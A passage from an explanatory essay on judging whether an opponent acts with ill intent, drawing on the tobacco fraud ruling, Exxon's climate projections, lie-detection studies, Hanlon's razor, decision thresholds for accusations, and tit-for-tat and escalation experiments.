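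A change in incentives only partly changed the companies' conduct. By the time of the trial, they had signed a settlement with forty-six states that restricted their conduct, and they argued that no further order was necessary. Kessler found that they hadn't fully complied with the settlement and were still making false and misleading statements. They may have been determined to deceive, or the settlement's penalties may simply have been too weak, so the test doesn't establish their motive.

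Competition like that between Firm A and Firm B can't explain much of the deception, because the manufacturers agreed at the start that none of them would seek an advantage by implying that its cigarettes were less risky than the others'. They faced other pressures, such as the risk of ruinous lawsuits if they told the truth, and well-meaning people in their place would have faced them too. The conflict was therefore partly structural, but this doesn't make the deception innocent.

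In a petition to the Supreme Court, R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued that the lower courts had not found that any individual said something they believed to be false. Altria (2010), the parent of Philip Morris, argued that those courts had inferred its intent from what other companies did. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010. This left the ruling in place without settling whether the objections were valid.

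R.J. Reynolds's objection overstates the gap, at least on the appeals court's reading. The US Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit cited Cullman's interview as an example of a finding, based on direct evidence, that a company representative had knowingly said something untrue. Like the companies, the judges were "dubious" of collective intent, the idea that a company can intend to deceive even if no single employee does. They upheld the ruling because Kessler had also found that senior executives knew. They added that reckless disregard for the truth would have been enough to prove fraud, so a fraud verdict doesn't always establish ill intent. Here, though, Kessler found that the companies had schemed "knowingly and intentionally" for financial gain.

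### Exxon's climate projections

In 2015 journalists discovered that scientists at the oil company Exxon had been warning its executives about global warming since the late 1970s. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes examined 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by the company's scientists to see how good their forecasts had been. Twelve of these documents and papers contained a total of 16 usable forecasts of global temperature. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the forecasts, usually with outside researchers, and had taken the other four from other people's work.

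Supran and colleagues compared each forecast with the temperatures that followed. Between 63% and 83% of the forecasts were consistent with what happened, depending on how they counted. On average the company's scientists had predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, against 0.19°C in a set of 18 academic and government forecasts. The researchers also gave each forecast a skill score, on which 100% is a perfect match and a score below zero means the forecast did worse than assuming no warming. The company's forecasts averaged 67% and the academic and government ones 69%.

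The company's leaders sounded much less sure in public. Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote in 2000 that scientists didn't understand the climate well enough "to make reasonable predictions". His successor, Rex Tillerson, called climate models "not competent" in 2013. In 2004 the company said that scientific uncertainties limited its ability to determine the human role in recent climate change, although its scientists had predicted around the early 1980s that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000. A 1988 memo set out a public strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect.

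As with tobacco, the main evidence of intent was the contrast between private and public statements. The accuracy of the forecasts attracted the headlines, but it is less relevant to intent than it looks. Nobody in 1982 could know which forecasts would come true, and an executive can sincerely distrust a model that later turns out to be right. What the scientists told management at the time is better evidence. Their forecasts were about as uncertain as independent ones, and they never suggested that human-caused warming would not occur.

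The direction of the scientists' errors offers some support, because it didn't consistently favour an oil company. When Supran and colleagues compared forecast and actual temperatures over time, six of the 16 forecasts missed, with two predicting too much warming and four too little. When they allowed for differences between the expected and actual build-up of greenhouse gases, most of the misses predicted too much. The public statements quoted in the paper all favour an oil company, but Supran and colleagues picked them as examples. An earlier study by Supran and Oreskes is better evidence that the public record was one-sided. It found that most of Mobil's and ExxonMobil Corp's public communications on climate change promoted doubt.

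ExxonMobil rejects the accusation. Its spokesman, Todd Spitler, told NPR that people who talk about what Exxon knew "are wrong in their conclusions" (Michigan Public, *Exxon climate predictions were accurate decades ago. Still it sowed doubt*, 2023). He said that the company's understanding had developed along with that of other scientists, and that critics had recast "well intended, internal policy debates" as a disinformation campaign. According to Scientific American, he also said that the company's research had led to nearly 150 papers, more than 50 of them peer-reviewed.

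The company's publications are good evidence against the charge that it hid its science. Five of the 12 documents with forecasts came from the peer-reviewed literature, where any climate scientist could read them. Supran and colleagues also found that the company more or less kept pace with other scientists, but neither that finding nor the publications rebut the charge that executives told the public something different.

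Spitler also cited a 2019 ruling that New York's attorney general had failed to prove ExxonMobil deceived investors about how climate change would affect its finances. Justice Barry Ostrager praised the company's "culture of disciplined analysis" and its staff's commitment to their duties. But he wrote that "this is a securities fraud case, not a climate change case". The ruling is some evidence about how ExxonMobil's staff prepared its accounts, but it has little bearing on what Raymond believed about climate models.

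Supran and Oreskes's paper discloses that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and have supported campaigns to sell off shares in them. This is a reason to check which statements they chose and how they described them, though it doesn't change the contents of the memos.

The evidence of ill intent is weaker than in the tobacco case. "The science is uncertain" is partly true, so a speaker can mislead people with it and still half believe it. It is hard to half believe that nicotine is like Gummi Bears. The published documents also include nothing quite like the warnings to Cullman, who received a particular finding and then denied it. A briefing with a forecast circulated widely among Exxon's managers in 1982, which makes ignorance at the top unlikely, though the briefing was eighteen years old when Raymond wrote that reasonable predictions were impossible.

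### What resists the tests

Comparing private statements with public ones is the most useful test, but a self-deceived manager passes it because hers match. If Firm A's research director has convinced herself that the product is safe, she will say so in her diary too. Her errors will probably all favour the firm, as they would if she were lying. Campaigners may be able to tell the difference by asking her to guarantee that the firm will pay the medical bills of anyone the product injures, since she has less reason to refuse if she believes it is safe. But she might also refuse because part of her suspects that it isn't, and then the request wouldn't distinguish her from a liar.

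No single probability of ill intent can describe an organisation with mixed motives, such as a firm whose scientists are scrupulous and whose marketing director is a liar. The campaigners can make the hypothesis more specific, for example "the person who approved the safety claim knew it was false". The appeals court in the tobacco case similarly looked at the state of mind of the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved each statement. In a contractor's case in the legal database vLex, an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had given the jury a faulty instruction about "collective knowledge", the idea that a company knows whatever its employees know between them.

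A specific hypothesis can also prevent unfair inferences in ExxonMobil's favour. Its accountants could be as meticulous as Ostrager said even if its public affairs staff mislead people.

Leaks are hard to weigh because somebody chose them. Suppose Firm A has 10,000 internal documents, and that at a perfectly decent firm each document has a 1 in 5,000 chance of looking terrible out of context. If the documents are independent, the chance that at least one of them looks terrible is:

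1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

A disgruntled employee who searches all 10,000 will therefore probably find one that looks terrible, even if the firm has done nothing wrong. If the same search would succeed at 99% of ill-intentioned firms, finding such a document raises the chance of ill intent only from 14% to 16%. The memo in the earlier calculation was much stronger evidence because it showed that the firm knew its claim was false, and few decent firms have a memo like that. Before using a leak, the campaigners should ask how many documents the leaker looked through, and read the documents that came just before and after the leaked one.

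Firm A can select documents too, by releasing only the reassuring ones. Selection is less of a problem in both documented cases than in a typical leak. In the tobacco trial, the companies could answer the government's exhibits with their own. Supran and colleagues used all the internal Exxon documents on the subject that they knew to be public, including an archive that ExxonMobil itself had provided, but they couldn't use documents that nobody had released.

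### Lies and faces

Campaigners who have no documents would probably struggle to tell whether the research director is lying to them in person. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of experiments in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly judged about 61% of true statements and about 48% of lies.

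People judge 47.55% of lies and 38.66% of true statements to be lies. The verdict "she's lying" therefore multiplies the odds that she is lying by 47.55 ÷ 38.66, or about 1.23. If the campaigners gave her a 10% chance of lying before the meeting, they should raise it to about 12% if they decide she looked shifty, or lower it to about 9% if they decide she seemed honest.

Sending someone with more experience doesn't help much. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, combined 108 studies and found that police officers, detectives, judges and psychologists were no more accurate than other people. Confidence was not significantly related to accuracy either, so the campaigner's certainty about the research director deserves no extra weight. Bond and DePaulo later found that people differed very little in their ability to spot lies, according to Science News' *Lie defectives*.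 The best individual scores, at about 75%, were no higher than the best that guessing would have produced.

Sending more people may not help either. Bond and DePaulo describe a worldwide stereotype that liars fidget, avoid eye contact and struggle to speak. Ten campaigners who share this stereotype and watch the same interview will tend to make the same mistake, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgments would be.

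The stereotype of a liar is particularly unfair to people who have been accused. Bond and DePaulo found that speakers look more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed, and suspect that worrying about their credibility makes honest people resemble the stereotype. A research director who thinks campaigners might picket her home has a very strong motive of this kind, so she may look deceptive even if she is honest.

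Most of the experiments used short statements from strangers, typically under a minute long, and few rewarded the judges for correct answers. People were somewhat better at judging lies when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them. Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which the judges already knew the speaker or had systematic aids, so the 54% accuracy figure doesn't apply to a campaigner who has followed the research director's work for years and can check her answers against the test results.

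## Whether intent should decide the response

Unless an incriminating memo turns up, the campaigners should put the chance that Firm A has ill intent at about 14%, because most firms in its position would also have released early. That makes it hard to decide how to treat the firm. Some people defend assuming it has no ill intent and being kind, some defend assuming it does and being angry, and others argue that motives don't matter.

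### Hanlon's razor

The best-known advice for being kind is Hanlon's razor: "Never attribute to malice that which is adequately explained by stupidity." Ballantyne and Ditto (2021), in *Hanlon's Razor*, knew of no earlier philosophical or scientific work that examined it directly. They read it as a presumption for cases where both explanations are plausible, which evidence can overturn. They take stupidity to include bad information, lapses of attention and circumstances that would mislead even a perfect reasoner. They take malice to include pride, prejudice and unwarranted self-interest, which makes it much broader than ill intent.

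Like the contrast between conflict theory and mistake theory, Hanlon's razor leaves out structural conflict. If Firm A released a product only because Firm B was about to, a campaigner who applies the razor mechanically will see that Firm A's managers were well informed, rule out stupidity, and conclude that they acted from malice.

The razor ought to help correct people's tendency to assume bad motives, but Ballantyne and Ditto conclude that we can't assume it makes people more accurate in general. They cite a 2020 study by Walmsley and O'Madagain, whose participants tended to expect other people to act on the worst of their motives. People do sometimes err out of malice, though, or out of malice and stupidity together, as Richard Nixon arguably did when he ordered a break-in at the office of a whistleblower's psychiatrist. In many disputes, one side hasn't erred at all. Ballantyne and Ditto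 therefore say we can't assume that stupidity is the more common cause.

This requirement is stricter than necessary. The razor would still help if malice were common, as long as more than half of the accusations people dropped because of it were false. The campaigners who accused fifty firms of malice were wrong about thirty of them. If using the razor leads them to drop twenty accusations, sixteen of them false, they are left with fourteen false accusations and four guilty firms that they missed, or eighteen mistakes instead of thirty. If sixteen of the twenty were true, they end up with forty-two mistakes. Ballantyne and Ditto are right that it takes an experiment to find out which case is closer to real life.

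The other defense is that the razor makes people more charitable, which might be worth some loss of accuracy. People who blame a conflict on opposed goals tend to be less cooperative and tolerant than people who don't. But calling someone a fool isn't very charitable, and a scientist who prizes her intelligence may mind it more than being called immoral. Observers may also decide that a mistake so easy to correct must be the fault of a bad person, and so attribute malice anyway. Ballantyne and Ditto suspect that the razor appeals to people partly because it lets them feel both cleverer than their opponents and generous toward them. Using the razor also means assuming that the opponent is the one who made the mistake.

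Dishonest people can also exploit Hanlon's razor. If Firm A's managers know that the campaigners forgive incompetence, they can easily pretend they had no idea.

Ballantyne and Ditto describe two extreme policies. The first is never to question other people's motives, because one doesn't know them. Joe Biden said in a 2015 speech at Yale that Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, gave him this advice when he was a young senator. Biden was disgusted that Jesse Helms had opposed a bill to help disabled people, and Mansfield told him that Helms and his wife had adopted a disabled boy. The story is in tension with the advice, since it only works by telling Biden something about Helms's motives. The second policy comes from a darkly comic 1973 essay on how to swim with sharks, which recommends treating every unidentified fish as a shark. Bad actors can exploit the first policy, and the second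 rules out cooperation with anyone. Ballantyne and Ditto want people to get better at telling malice from stupidity, but admit that Hanlon's razor offers no method for doing so.

### Looking past the state of mind

Whether an opponent has ill intent may be the wrong question for campaigners to ask. In 2017 Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, wrote that being able to expect good intentions in conversation is a valuable public good, and that attacks on people's intentions use it up. He was writing about small, high-trust communities, and he allowed that the damage is sometimes worth it to stop a bad actor. Hoffman replied in *Bad intent is a disposition, not a feeling* (2017) that this puts too much weight on conscious intent.

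Hoffman gives the example of a company that tests many versions of its marketing, keeps whichever attracts the most customers, and never asks why it works. Nothing in this procedure favors true claims over false ones, and most possible claims are false, so the company will end up saying false things even though nobody decided to lie. Outsiders can see this pattern without knowing what anyone at the company was thinking, so an assurance that nobody secretly planned the lies is irrelevant.

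This is a convincing way to predict behavior. If Firm A chooses its slogans like this, it will go on misleading customers, and the campaigners can say so without knowing what anyone there intended. It is less convincing as a definition of bad intent. The commenter Alexander Gordon-Brown pointed out that we still need words for an insurance salesman who sells people things he knows they don't need. A commenter who had practiced criminal law objected to Hoffman's remark that a guilty mind "is not really a thing", and listed the four states of mind in the *Model Penal Code*. Hoffman then proposed comparing people's behavior with what a reasonable person acting in good faith would have done. That standard is sensible but close to a test for negligence, which falls short of ill intent.

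By 2023 Soares had moved some way towards Hoffman's view. *Enemies vs Malefactors* (Soares, 2023) was partly a response to the case of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose former allies were arguing about whether he had meant to exploit them. Soares suspects that most people who exploit a community believe their own excuses, so a community that defends itself only against conscious malice will miss most of the harm. He suggests the word "malefactor" for anyone with a pattern of ill effects, whatever they intended. He thinks debates about whether such a person is malicious should count as recreation, unless there are documents to settle the matter.

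Soares admits that he doesn't know how to do this without hurting a lot of harmless people. Part of the difficulty is that a pattern of harm depends on opportunity. A firm that sells ten million units will injure a hundred times as many customers as one that sells ten thousand, even if its product is ten times safer. Firm A has the opposite problem, since one early release isn't a pattern. And if future behaviour is what matters, as Soares says, then intent is relevant because it helps to predict that behaviour. A careless firm might be grateful for a safety checklist, whereas a dishonest one will work out how to pass it without making its product safer.

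Hidden motives may also be too common to be a useful warning sign. *Assume Bad Faith* (Davis, 2023) defines "bad faith" as acting for reasons other than those one professes, and distinguishes it from ill intent. A uniformed soldier who shoots at you is acting in good faith, because he is openly trying to kill you. A company representative who enters a labor negotiation with no intention of compromising is acting in bad faith, but may not wish anyone harm. Davis thinks nearly everybody has undisclosed motives, so a community that consistently expelled people for bad faith would have no members.

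Davis's evidence is that disagreements last so long. If you think a concert is on Thursday, and a friend who has just checked the website tells you it's on Friday, you change your mind immediately. People rarely do this in arguments they care about, and he infers that they must want something besides the right answer. A skeptic might doubt that this inference holds in general, and one of the essay's readers did object that honest people can start from different assumptions. Honest people can also doubt each other's competence. Firm A and the campaigners can't simply look up whether six weeks of tests is enough.

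The practical advice in *Assume Bad Faith* doesn't depend on that inference. By default, the campaigners should answer the claims in Firm A's safety report and treat the motives behind it as off topic. If the firm stonewalls, they can raise motives, but they should name a specific one, because "You're arguing in bad faith" gives the research director nothing to reply to. If they say "You're defending six-week tests because longer ones would have missed the Christmas season," she can rebut it, for instance by showing that she chose six weeks before anyone had set a launch date.

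Naming the motive can also uncover a conflict that the parties have disguised as a disagreement. Davis imagines a factory owner who wants to build on wetlands and an environmental group that wants to stop him. The regulator can consider only the welfare of birds, so the two sides produce rival studies of whether the factory's gas makes birds sad. They would do better to bargain over the wetlands and leave the science undistorted. One reader replied that Davis had overlooked the purpose of the norm of assuming good faith. People in conflict tend to exaggerate each other's mistakes, and the norm restrains them even if it doesn't describe human nature accurately.

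Some people would call an opponent an enemy even without malice. Suppose Firm A depends on fast releases, the campaigners exist to slow them down, and neither expects to win the other over soon. They will be working against each other for years. If the campaigners refuse to admit this because the managers are nice people, they may keep losing to a firm that does admit it. On this view, the campaigners should plan to win, but obey the law, tell the truth and negotiate wherever interests overlap.

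That is a fair description of structural conflict, and it justifies pressure but not hostile tactics. The word "enemy" is dangerous, though, because a strategist may use it in this neutral sense at a meeting and a volunteer may take it as permission to picket someone's home. People who use the word may also start to count every gain for the other side as a loss for their own, even though the campaigners would benefit if Firm A had more money and spent it on testers.

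### What an accusation needs

In *The Problems with Blaming*, Blumoff quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that blaming someone means judging the person in view of the circumstances, not just judging that something bad happened. So evidence that Firm A's product hurt people isn't enough to justify blame. The campaigners also need to know who made the decision, what they knew and what else they could have done. Accusing a manager of a vice, such as greed or cruelty, takes even more evidence, because a vice is a lasting trait and the release was a single act.

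The campaigners may not need to prove ill intent to blame the managers, though. According to *Blaming for Unreasonableness* (Ayars, 2021), many philosophers hold that a person is blameworthy for a wrong act only if it expressed "ill will", meaning roughly an objectionable lack of concern for morality or for other people's interests. This doesn't require malice, so reckless managers could easily have ill will in this sense. If the campaigners can show that the managers read a warning and ignored it, they can make the severe accusation "you gambled with your customers' health" without claiming that the managers knew anyone would fall ill.

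"Liar" is different, because most people take it to mean that the speaker knew the statement was false. Scott Alexander's *Against Lie Inflation* (2019) objects to using the word for people who honestly report biased beliefs, such as an entrepreneur so caught up in hype that he makes absurd predictions. He compares this to a friend who said she had abused her boyfriend because she sometimes cried when he refused her a favor, which made him feel guilty. He thought that, by her definition, everyone has abused someone.

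*On Lies and Liars* takes the opposite view. It considers someone who has missed four deadlines in a row and then gives a fifth over-optimistic one. The essay concedes that calling this a lie is non-standard, but recommends it as the easiest way to convey that the person could simply stop saying false things.

Under the broad definition, calling someone a liar gives listeners little information. Suppose that ten firms in a hundred knowingly deceive their customers and another fifty deceive themselves. If "liar" covers only the ten, anyone who believes the accusation knows what the firm did. If it covers all sixty, the chance that a "liar" knowingly deceived anyone is only about 17%, but listeners who are used to the narrow meaning will assume that it did. Quillette's *The Boy Who Inflated the Concept of Wolf* (2019) calls this stretching "concept inflation", because it dilutes a word much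 as printing money dilutes a currency. Prospect's *We shouldn’t overuse the term liar* similarly argues that people who call everyone a liar have no words left for exceptional wrongdoing.

Under a narrow definition, real liars can escape the charge by claiming they were only biased. The campaigners can deal with this without widening the definition. The statement "Firm A has promised test results by a certain date five times, and missed the date every time" gives people a reason not to rely on the sixth promise, and anyone can check it.

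### Arguments and testimony

Even a well-supported accusation of bad faith doesn't refute the accused person's argument. If the research director publishes her data and calculations, the campaigners can check them, and her motives don't affect whether the calculations are correct. In another 2019 essay, *Caution on Bias Arguments*, Alexander observes that critics can find a bias to explain away almost any opinion. He might be expected to lean conservative as a well-off white man and liberal as an atheist psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, so people on either side have an excuse to ignore him. If the campaigners and the research director dismiss each other this way, neither side learns anything about the product.

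Motive does matter when people have to rely on someone's word. Suppose the campaigners think the product has a 50% chance of being safe. An impartial laboratory would call 95% of safe products safe, and 5% of unsafe ones. If it calls this product safe, the chance rises to 95%. Firm A would call 99% of safe products safe, but also 90% of unsafe ones, so its assurance raises the chance only to about 52%.

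With these invented numbers, the firm's assurance is almost no evidence that its product is safe, but the campaigners shouldn't treat it as evidence that the product is unsafe. If the firm says that its own product is unsafe, they should believe it. It would say this of 10% of unsafe products and 1% of safe ones, so the chance that the product is unsafe is about 91%.

Most real arguments include some testimony. Even if the director's calculations are perfect, the campaigners are relying on her to have included all the tests. Because it matters who selected the evidence, Davis thinks people should be free to point out each other's biases. The campaigners can decide how far to trust the director's selection without knowing whether she is lying or fooling herself. In Davis's example, someone who tells you that a green apple is red misleads you equally whether he is lying or wearing tinted glasses.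 The difference matters afterwards, because someone wearing tinted glasses may take them off if you remind him, whereas a liar will make up something else.

### A threshold for each measure

How sure the campaigners need to be of ill intent depends on what they plan to do. A commenter on Hoffman's essay argues that being swindled can be ruinous, while suspecting an honest person may do little harm, so it could make sense to suspect three times as many people as are guilty. If those suspects include everyone who is guilty, one in three of them is. Suspicion is then worthwhile on average if missing a swindler does more than twice as much harm as suspecting an honest person.

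To make this general, let p be the probability that Firm A has ill intent. Let C be the cost of using some measure on a well-meaning firm, and L the loss from not using it on an ill-meaning one. Using the measure risks an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and not using it risks an expected loss of p × L. The measure is worth taking when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

p > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose L is 6. Denouncing the managers as poisoners would do a lot of damage if they were decent people, so its C is 4. An independent audit of the firm's test results would only be a nuisance to them, so its C is 0.5.

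denunciation: 4 ÷ (4 + 6) = 40%

audit: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 6) ≈ 8%

At 14%, Firm A warrants the audit but not the denunciation. Denouncing it would have an expected cost of 3.44 and avoid an expected loss of 0.84. Auditing it would avoid the same loss at an expected cost of 0.43.

The audit was worth asking for even before the release, because the campaigners' initial estimate that 10% of firms in Firm A's position had ill intent was already above 8%. They could therefore routinely ask for audits of both firms, without accusing anybody. If an audit also caught honest mistakes before customers did, it might benefit a well-meaning firm on balance. C would then be below zero, and the campaigners could ignore intent, as Soares recommends. Intent matters most for measures that would badly hurt an innocent target.

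L is the loss from not using a particular measure, so it depends on what else the campaigners are doing. If the audit would already prevent 5 of the 6 points of loss, leaving out the denunciation loses only 1, and the threshold for adding it rises to 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. The memo that would raise the estimate to 83% would then only narrowly justify denunciation. If a slightly less damning memo left the estimate below 80%, the campaigners should stop at the audit.

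A threshold of 40% may also strike people as far too low for calling someone a poisoner. If the campaigners denounced ten firms that were each 40% likely to be guilty, they would expect to slander six innocent ones. Anyone who finds this unacceptable thinks C is higher than 4. A court that convicts only above 95% in effect treats a wrongful conviction as nineteen times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. Some people would refuse to threaten a manager's family at any probability, and no value of C represents that view.

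The formula also omits effects on third parties. Let T be the net harm to them, whatever the target's intent. The threshold becomes (C + T) ÷ (C + L). If denouncing Firm A frightened honest scientists at other companies into silence, a harm of 1, the threshold would rise from 40% to 50%. If the audit did the same amount of harm, perhaps by exposing patients' records, its threshold would rise to 23% and Firm A would no longer meet it. If a denunciation did third parties more good than harm, perhaps by deterring other firms from lying, T would be negative and the threshold would fall.

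Finally, the formula assumes that Firm A's motives stay the same whatever the campaigners do. Suppose that denunciation would make one in four well-meaning management teams resentful enough to hide bad results, at a loss of 6 each time. That adds 1.5 to the expected loss from denouncing a well-meaning firm and raises the threshold to 5.5 ÷ 11.5, or about 48%. An audit, by contrast, could deter managers who are tempted to hide a bad result, if they expect the auditors to find it.

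## How hostility escalates between two parties

If campaigners denounce Firm A, the firm can respond, and the campaigners can respond in turn. This exchange can harm both sides more than the original offence did, even if neither wants a feud. The threshold for denouncing the firm doesn't account for most of that harm.

### Tit-for-tat with mistakes

Suppose the campaigners and Firm A deal with each other every month. The firm can send its latest test data or withhold it. The campaigners can raise their worries privately or give the most alarming page to a newspaper. As in the prisoner's dilemma again, each side scores 3 if both behave well and 1 if both behave badly. If only one behaves badly, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. In any single month, each side scores more by behaving badly, whatever the other does. Over many months, either side can retaliate so that the other gains nothing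 overall by behaving badly.

The simplest way to do this is tit-for-tat, in which a player behaves well in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won a computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised in 1980. Two tit-for-tat players who never make a mistake score 3 every month.

Then, in May, a clerk at Firm A forgets to send the data.

| Month | Firm A | Campaigners | Scores (firm, campaigners) |
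|---|---|---|---|
| April | Sends data | Private letter | 3, 3 |
| May | Withholds data by mistake | Private letter | 5, 0 |
| June | Sends data | Newspaper | 0, 5 |
| July | Withholds data | Private letter | 5, 0 |
| August | Sends data | Newspaper | 0, 5 |

This goes on until somebody makes another mistake, and meanwhile each side averages 2.5 instead of 3. Apart from the clerk's slip, every bad act on either side is a fair response to the one before it, so both sides can honestly say that they only retaliate.

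A second mistake may end the feud or deepen it. If it is the firm's turn to withhold the data and someone sends it by accident, both sides have behaved well and peace returns. If the campaigners' letter reaches a newspaper by accident in the same month, both have behaved badly, and they score 1 each until the next mistake. In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its months at peace, half in the alternating feud and a quarter in open hostility:

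¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

They would do just as well tossing a coin each month. Making fewer mistakes doesn't raise the long-run average, because the mistakes that end feuds become rarer along with the mistakes that start them.

### Generosity and contrition

The campaigners could let some offences pass. Call the chance that they forgive one q. If Firm A withholds data once on purpose and then goes back to behaving well, it gains 2 points that month (5 instead of 3). It loses 3 points the next month (0 instead of 3) if the campaigners retaliate, which has a probability of 1 − q. The firm has nothing to gain from the offence as long as:

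2 ≤ 3 × (1 − q), so q ≤ 1/3

The campaigners can therefore safely forgive one offence in three, chosen at random. Game theorists call this generous tit-for-tat. If both sides play it, a feud lasts for two retaliations on average. If 1% of each side's moves are mistakes, each side averages about 2.97 points per round in the long run, compared with 2.25 under strict tit-for-tat.

More forgiveness than this invites abuse. If the campaigners forgave nine offences in ten, a firm that withheld its data every month would average 4.6 and the campaigners 0.1. If they forgave everything, the firm would get 5 every month and the campaigners would get nothing. Even managers without malice could take advantage of this if they were under pressure and noticed that withholding data had no consequences.

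In contrite tit-for-tat, a player who has behaved badly by mistake ends the feud by accepting one retaliation without answering it. Firm A would send its data in June, put up with the bad press, and send its data again in July. Deliberate cheats gain nothing from this because the campaigners still punish every offence. But it works only if the offender knows about the offence. If Firm A did send the May data and the email went to the campaigners' spam folder, the firm will see the June newspaper story as unprovoked and retaliate. Generosity can still help after such a misunderstanding, unlike contrition.

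Wu and Axelrod (1995) compared these remedies in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, using tournaments, simulations and theoretical analysis. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who made no allowance for mistakes. Contrite tit-for-tat was even better at quickly restoring cooperation with players who did allow for them.

They also examined Pavlov, a strategy that switches behaviour after a low score. Two Pavlov players recover quickly if one behaves badly by mistake. That player scores 5 and keeps behaving badly, while the other scores 0 and switches to behaving badly. Both then score 1, so both switch back to behaving well. But against someone who always behaves badly, a Pavlov player behaves well every other round, scoring 0 and 1 alternately and averaging 0.5, about half of what tit-for-tat gets.

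### Why replies come out harder

The offences in the tit-for-tat feud never get bigger, but in real quarrels they often do, and this can happen even between people who are trying to be fair.

*Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) showed such escalation in an experiment with six pairs of volunteers. Each volunteer rested their left index finger in a support, with a force sensor on top. First, a motor pressed on one person's finger with a force of 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of a 25-gram object. The two then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds, each told to use exactly the force they had just felt. Neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose significantly in every pair. The average increase was 38% per turn, enough to multiply the force about thirteen times in eight turns.

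To find out why, the researchers tested another twelve people alone. A motor pressed on each person's finger, and the person then tried to reproduce the force. People consistently pressed too hard when they pressed on their own finger directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensations its own movements will cause and tones them down, so a force feels about half as strong when we produce it ourselves. This means that when two children each insist the other hit harder, both may be honestly describing what they felt.

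The joystick result is a reason not to extend this finding to public disputes. The distortion largely disappeared when people acted through a machine instead of directly with a finger, and a press release is also indirect. People may well underestimate how much their own insults hurt, but something else would have to cause it.

Hostility escalates by the same arithmetic whatever the reason. If each side answers every blow 38% harder, the force nearly doubles each time both have had a turn (1.38 × 1.38 ≈ 1.9). If the campaigners deliberately answer at 70% of the force they received, the product is 1.38 × 0.7 ≈ 0.97, and the quarrel slowly dies down even though Firm A still hits back 38% harder. One side can therefore stop the escalation alone, provided it can judge how hard it is hitting.

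People may also disagree about whether an act was hostile at all. The psychologist Boaz Keysar and colleagues ran five experiments on this, published in 2008 as *Reciprocity Is Not Give and Take*. They used a dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide some money. In the two versions described by Scientific American, some dictators began with $100 and gave part of it to the other player, while others began with nothing and took part of the other player's $100. When the roles were reversed, people repaid giving in equal measure but responded more selfishly to taking, even when giving and taking had left them with the same amount. They also rated a dictator who gave them $50 as more generous than one who took $30 and left them with $70.

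Campaigners and companies can easily misjudge each other in this way. If Firm A sends half of its test files, its managers feel they have given away confidential documents. The campaigners, who think the public has a right to all the files, feel the firm has taken half. Each side will think its own reply is fair and the other's is mean. The experiments used strangers and modest sums, but people who already distrust each other have less reason to overlook such a difference.

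People also seem to punish bad intentions more readily than they reward good ones. In *An Experimental Study of Asymmetric Reciprocity* (2002), Offerman found that people were more likely to lower someone's earnings in response to bad intentions than to raise them in response to good ones. If the campaigners react like this, one leaked insult could undo the goodwill from several months of prompt replies by the firm.

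### Threats on a one-lane road

Deutsch and Krauss (1960) studied what happens when people can obstruct each other. In their trucking game, described in Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016), each woman in a pair ran a haulage company, Acme or Bolt. Each player earned 60 cents for a delivery, minus 1 cent for every second it took. The quick route had a stretch only wide enough for one truck, so if the two met there, one had to back up. Each player also had a long route of her own, but lost 10 cents every time she took it.

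In one condition, neither player could threaten the other. In another, only Acme had a gate, which she could close to keep Bolt off the narrow road. In the third, both players had gates.

| Gates | Result |
|---|---|
| None | The players learned to take turns, and both made a profit on average |
| Acme only | Both did worse than players without gates, though Acme lost less than Bolt |
| Both | Both did worst of all, with long stand-offs in the middle of the road |

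The most surprising result is that Acme, the only player who could threaten, earned less than players who couldn't threaten anybody. Bolt did better when she had no gate to respond with than when she had one. Since a delivery that takes more than a minute loses money, a player who spends ninety seconds showing that she won't back down loses 30 cents, even if the other player gives way.

PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* describes a second experiment, from 1962, in which Deutsch and Krauss gave the players headphones so that they could speak to each other. Being able to talk made no significant difference to their earnings, and pairs who talked more did not earn more. But many players in games of this kind learned to deal with the threats over time, and their earnings improved.

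Closing a gate puts pressure on the other side without insulting them, so the experiment is better evidence about lawsuits and boycotts than about calling people poisoners. Both sides in the experiment also want to use the same road. If the campaigners' aim is to stop Firm A's truck, a stand-off in the middle is a success for them. The result applies when the campaigners need something from the firm, such as its data, and the firm can delay something of theirs in return.

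Whether a threat deters or provokes may also depend on whether the target can arm itself. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* proposes this as a partial explanation of why earlier studies contradict each other. Laboratory experiments often hold each side's power constant, but outside the laboratory the weaker party to an argument can fetch a weapon, as in many accounts of homicides. A small company with no money for lawyers may give in to a threatened lawsuit, but Firm A can respond to the campaigners' threat by hiring a larger legal team than theirs.

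### When a hostile act is informative

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, analyse two further causes of conflict, mistrust and misunderstanding. "Mistrust" is uncertainty about what the other side wants or is able to do. "Misunderstanding" is uncertainty about what the other side believes, including what it believes about us. They use "misperception" for imperfect observation of what the other side did, as with the email in the spam folder.

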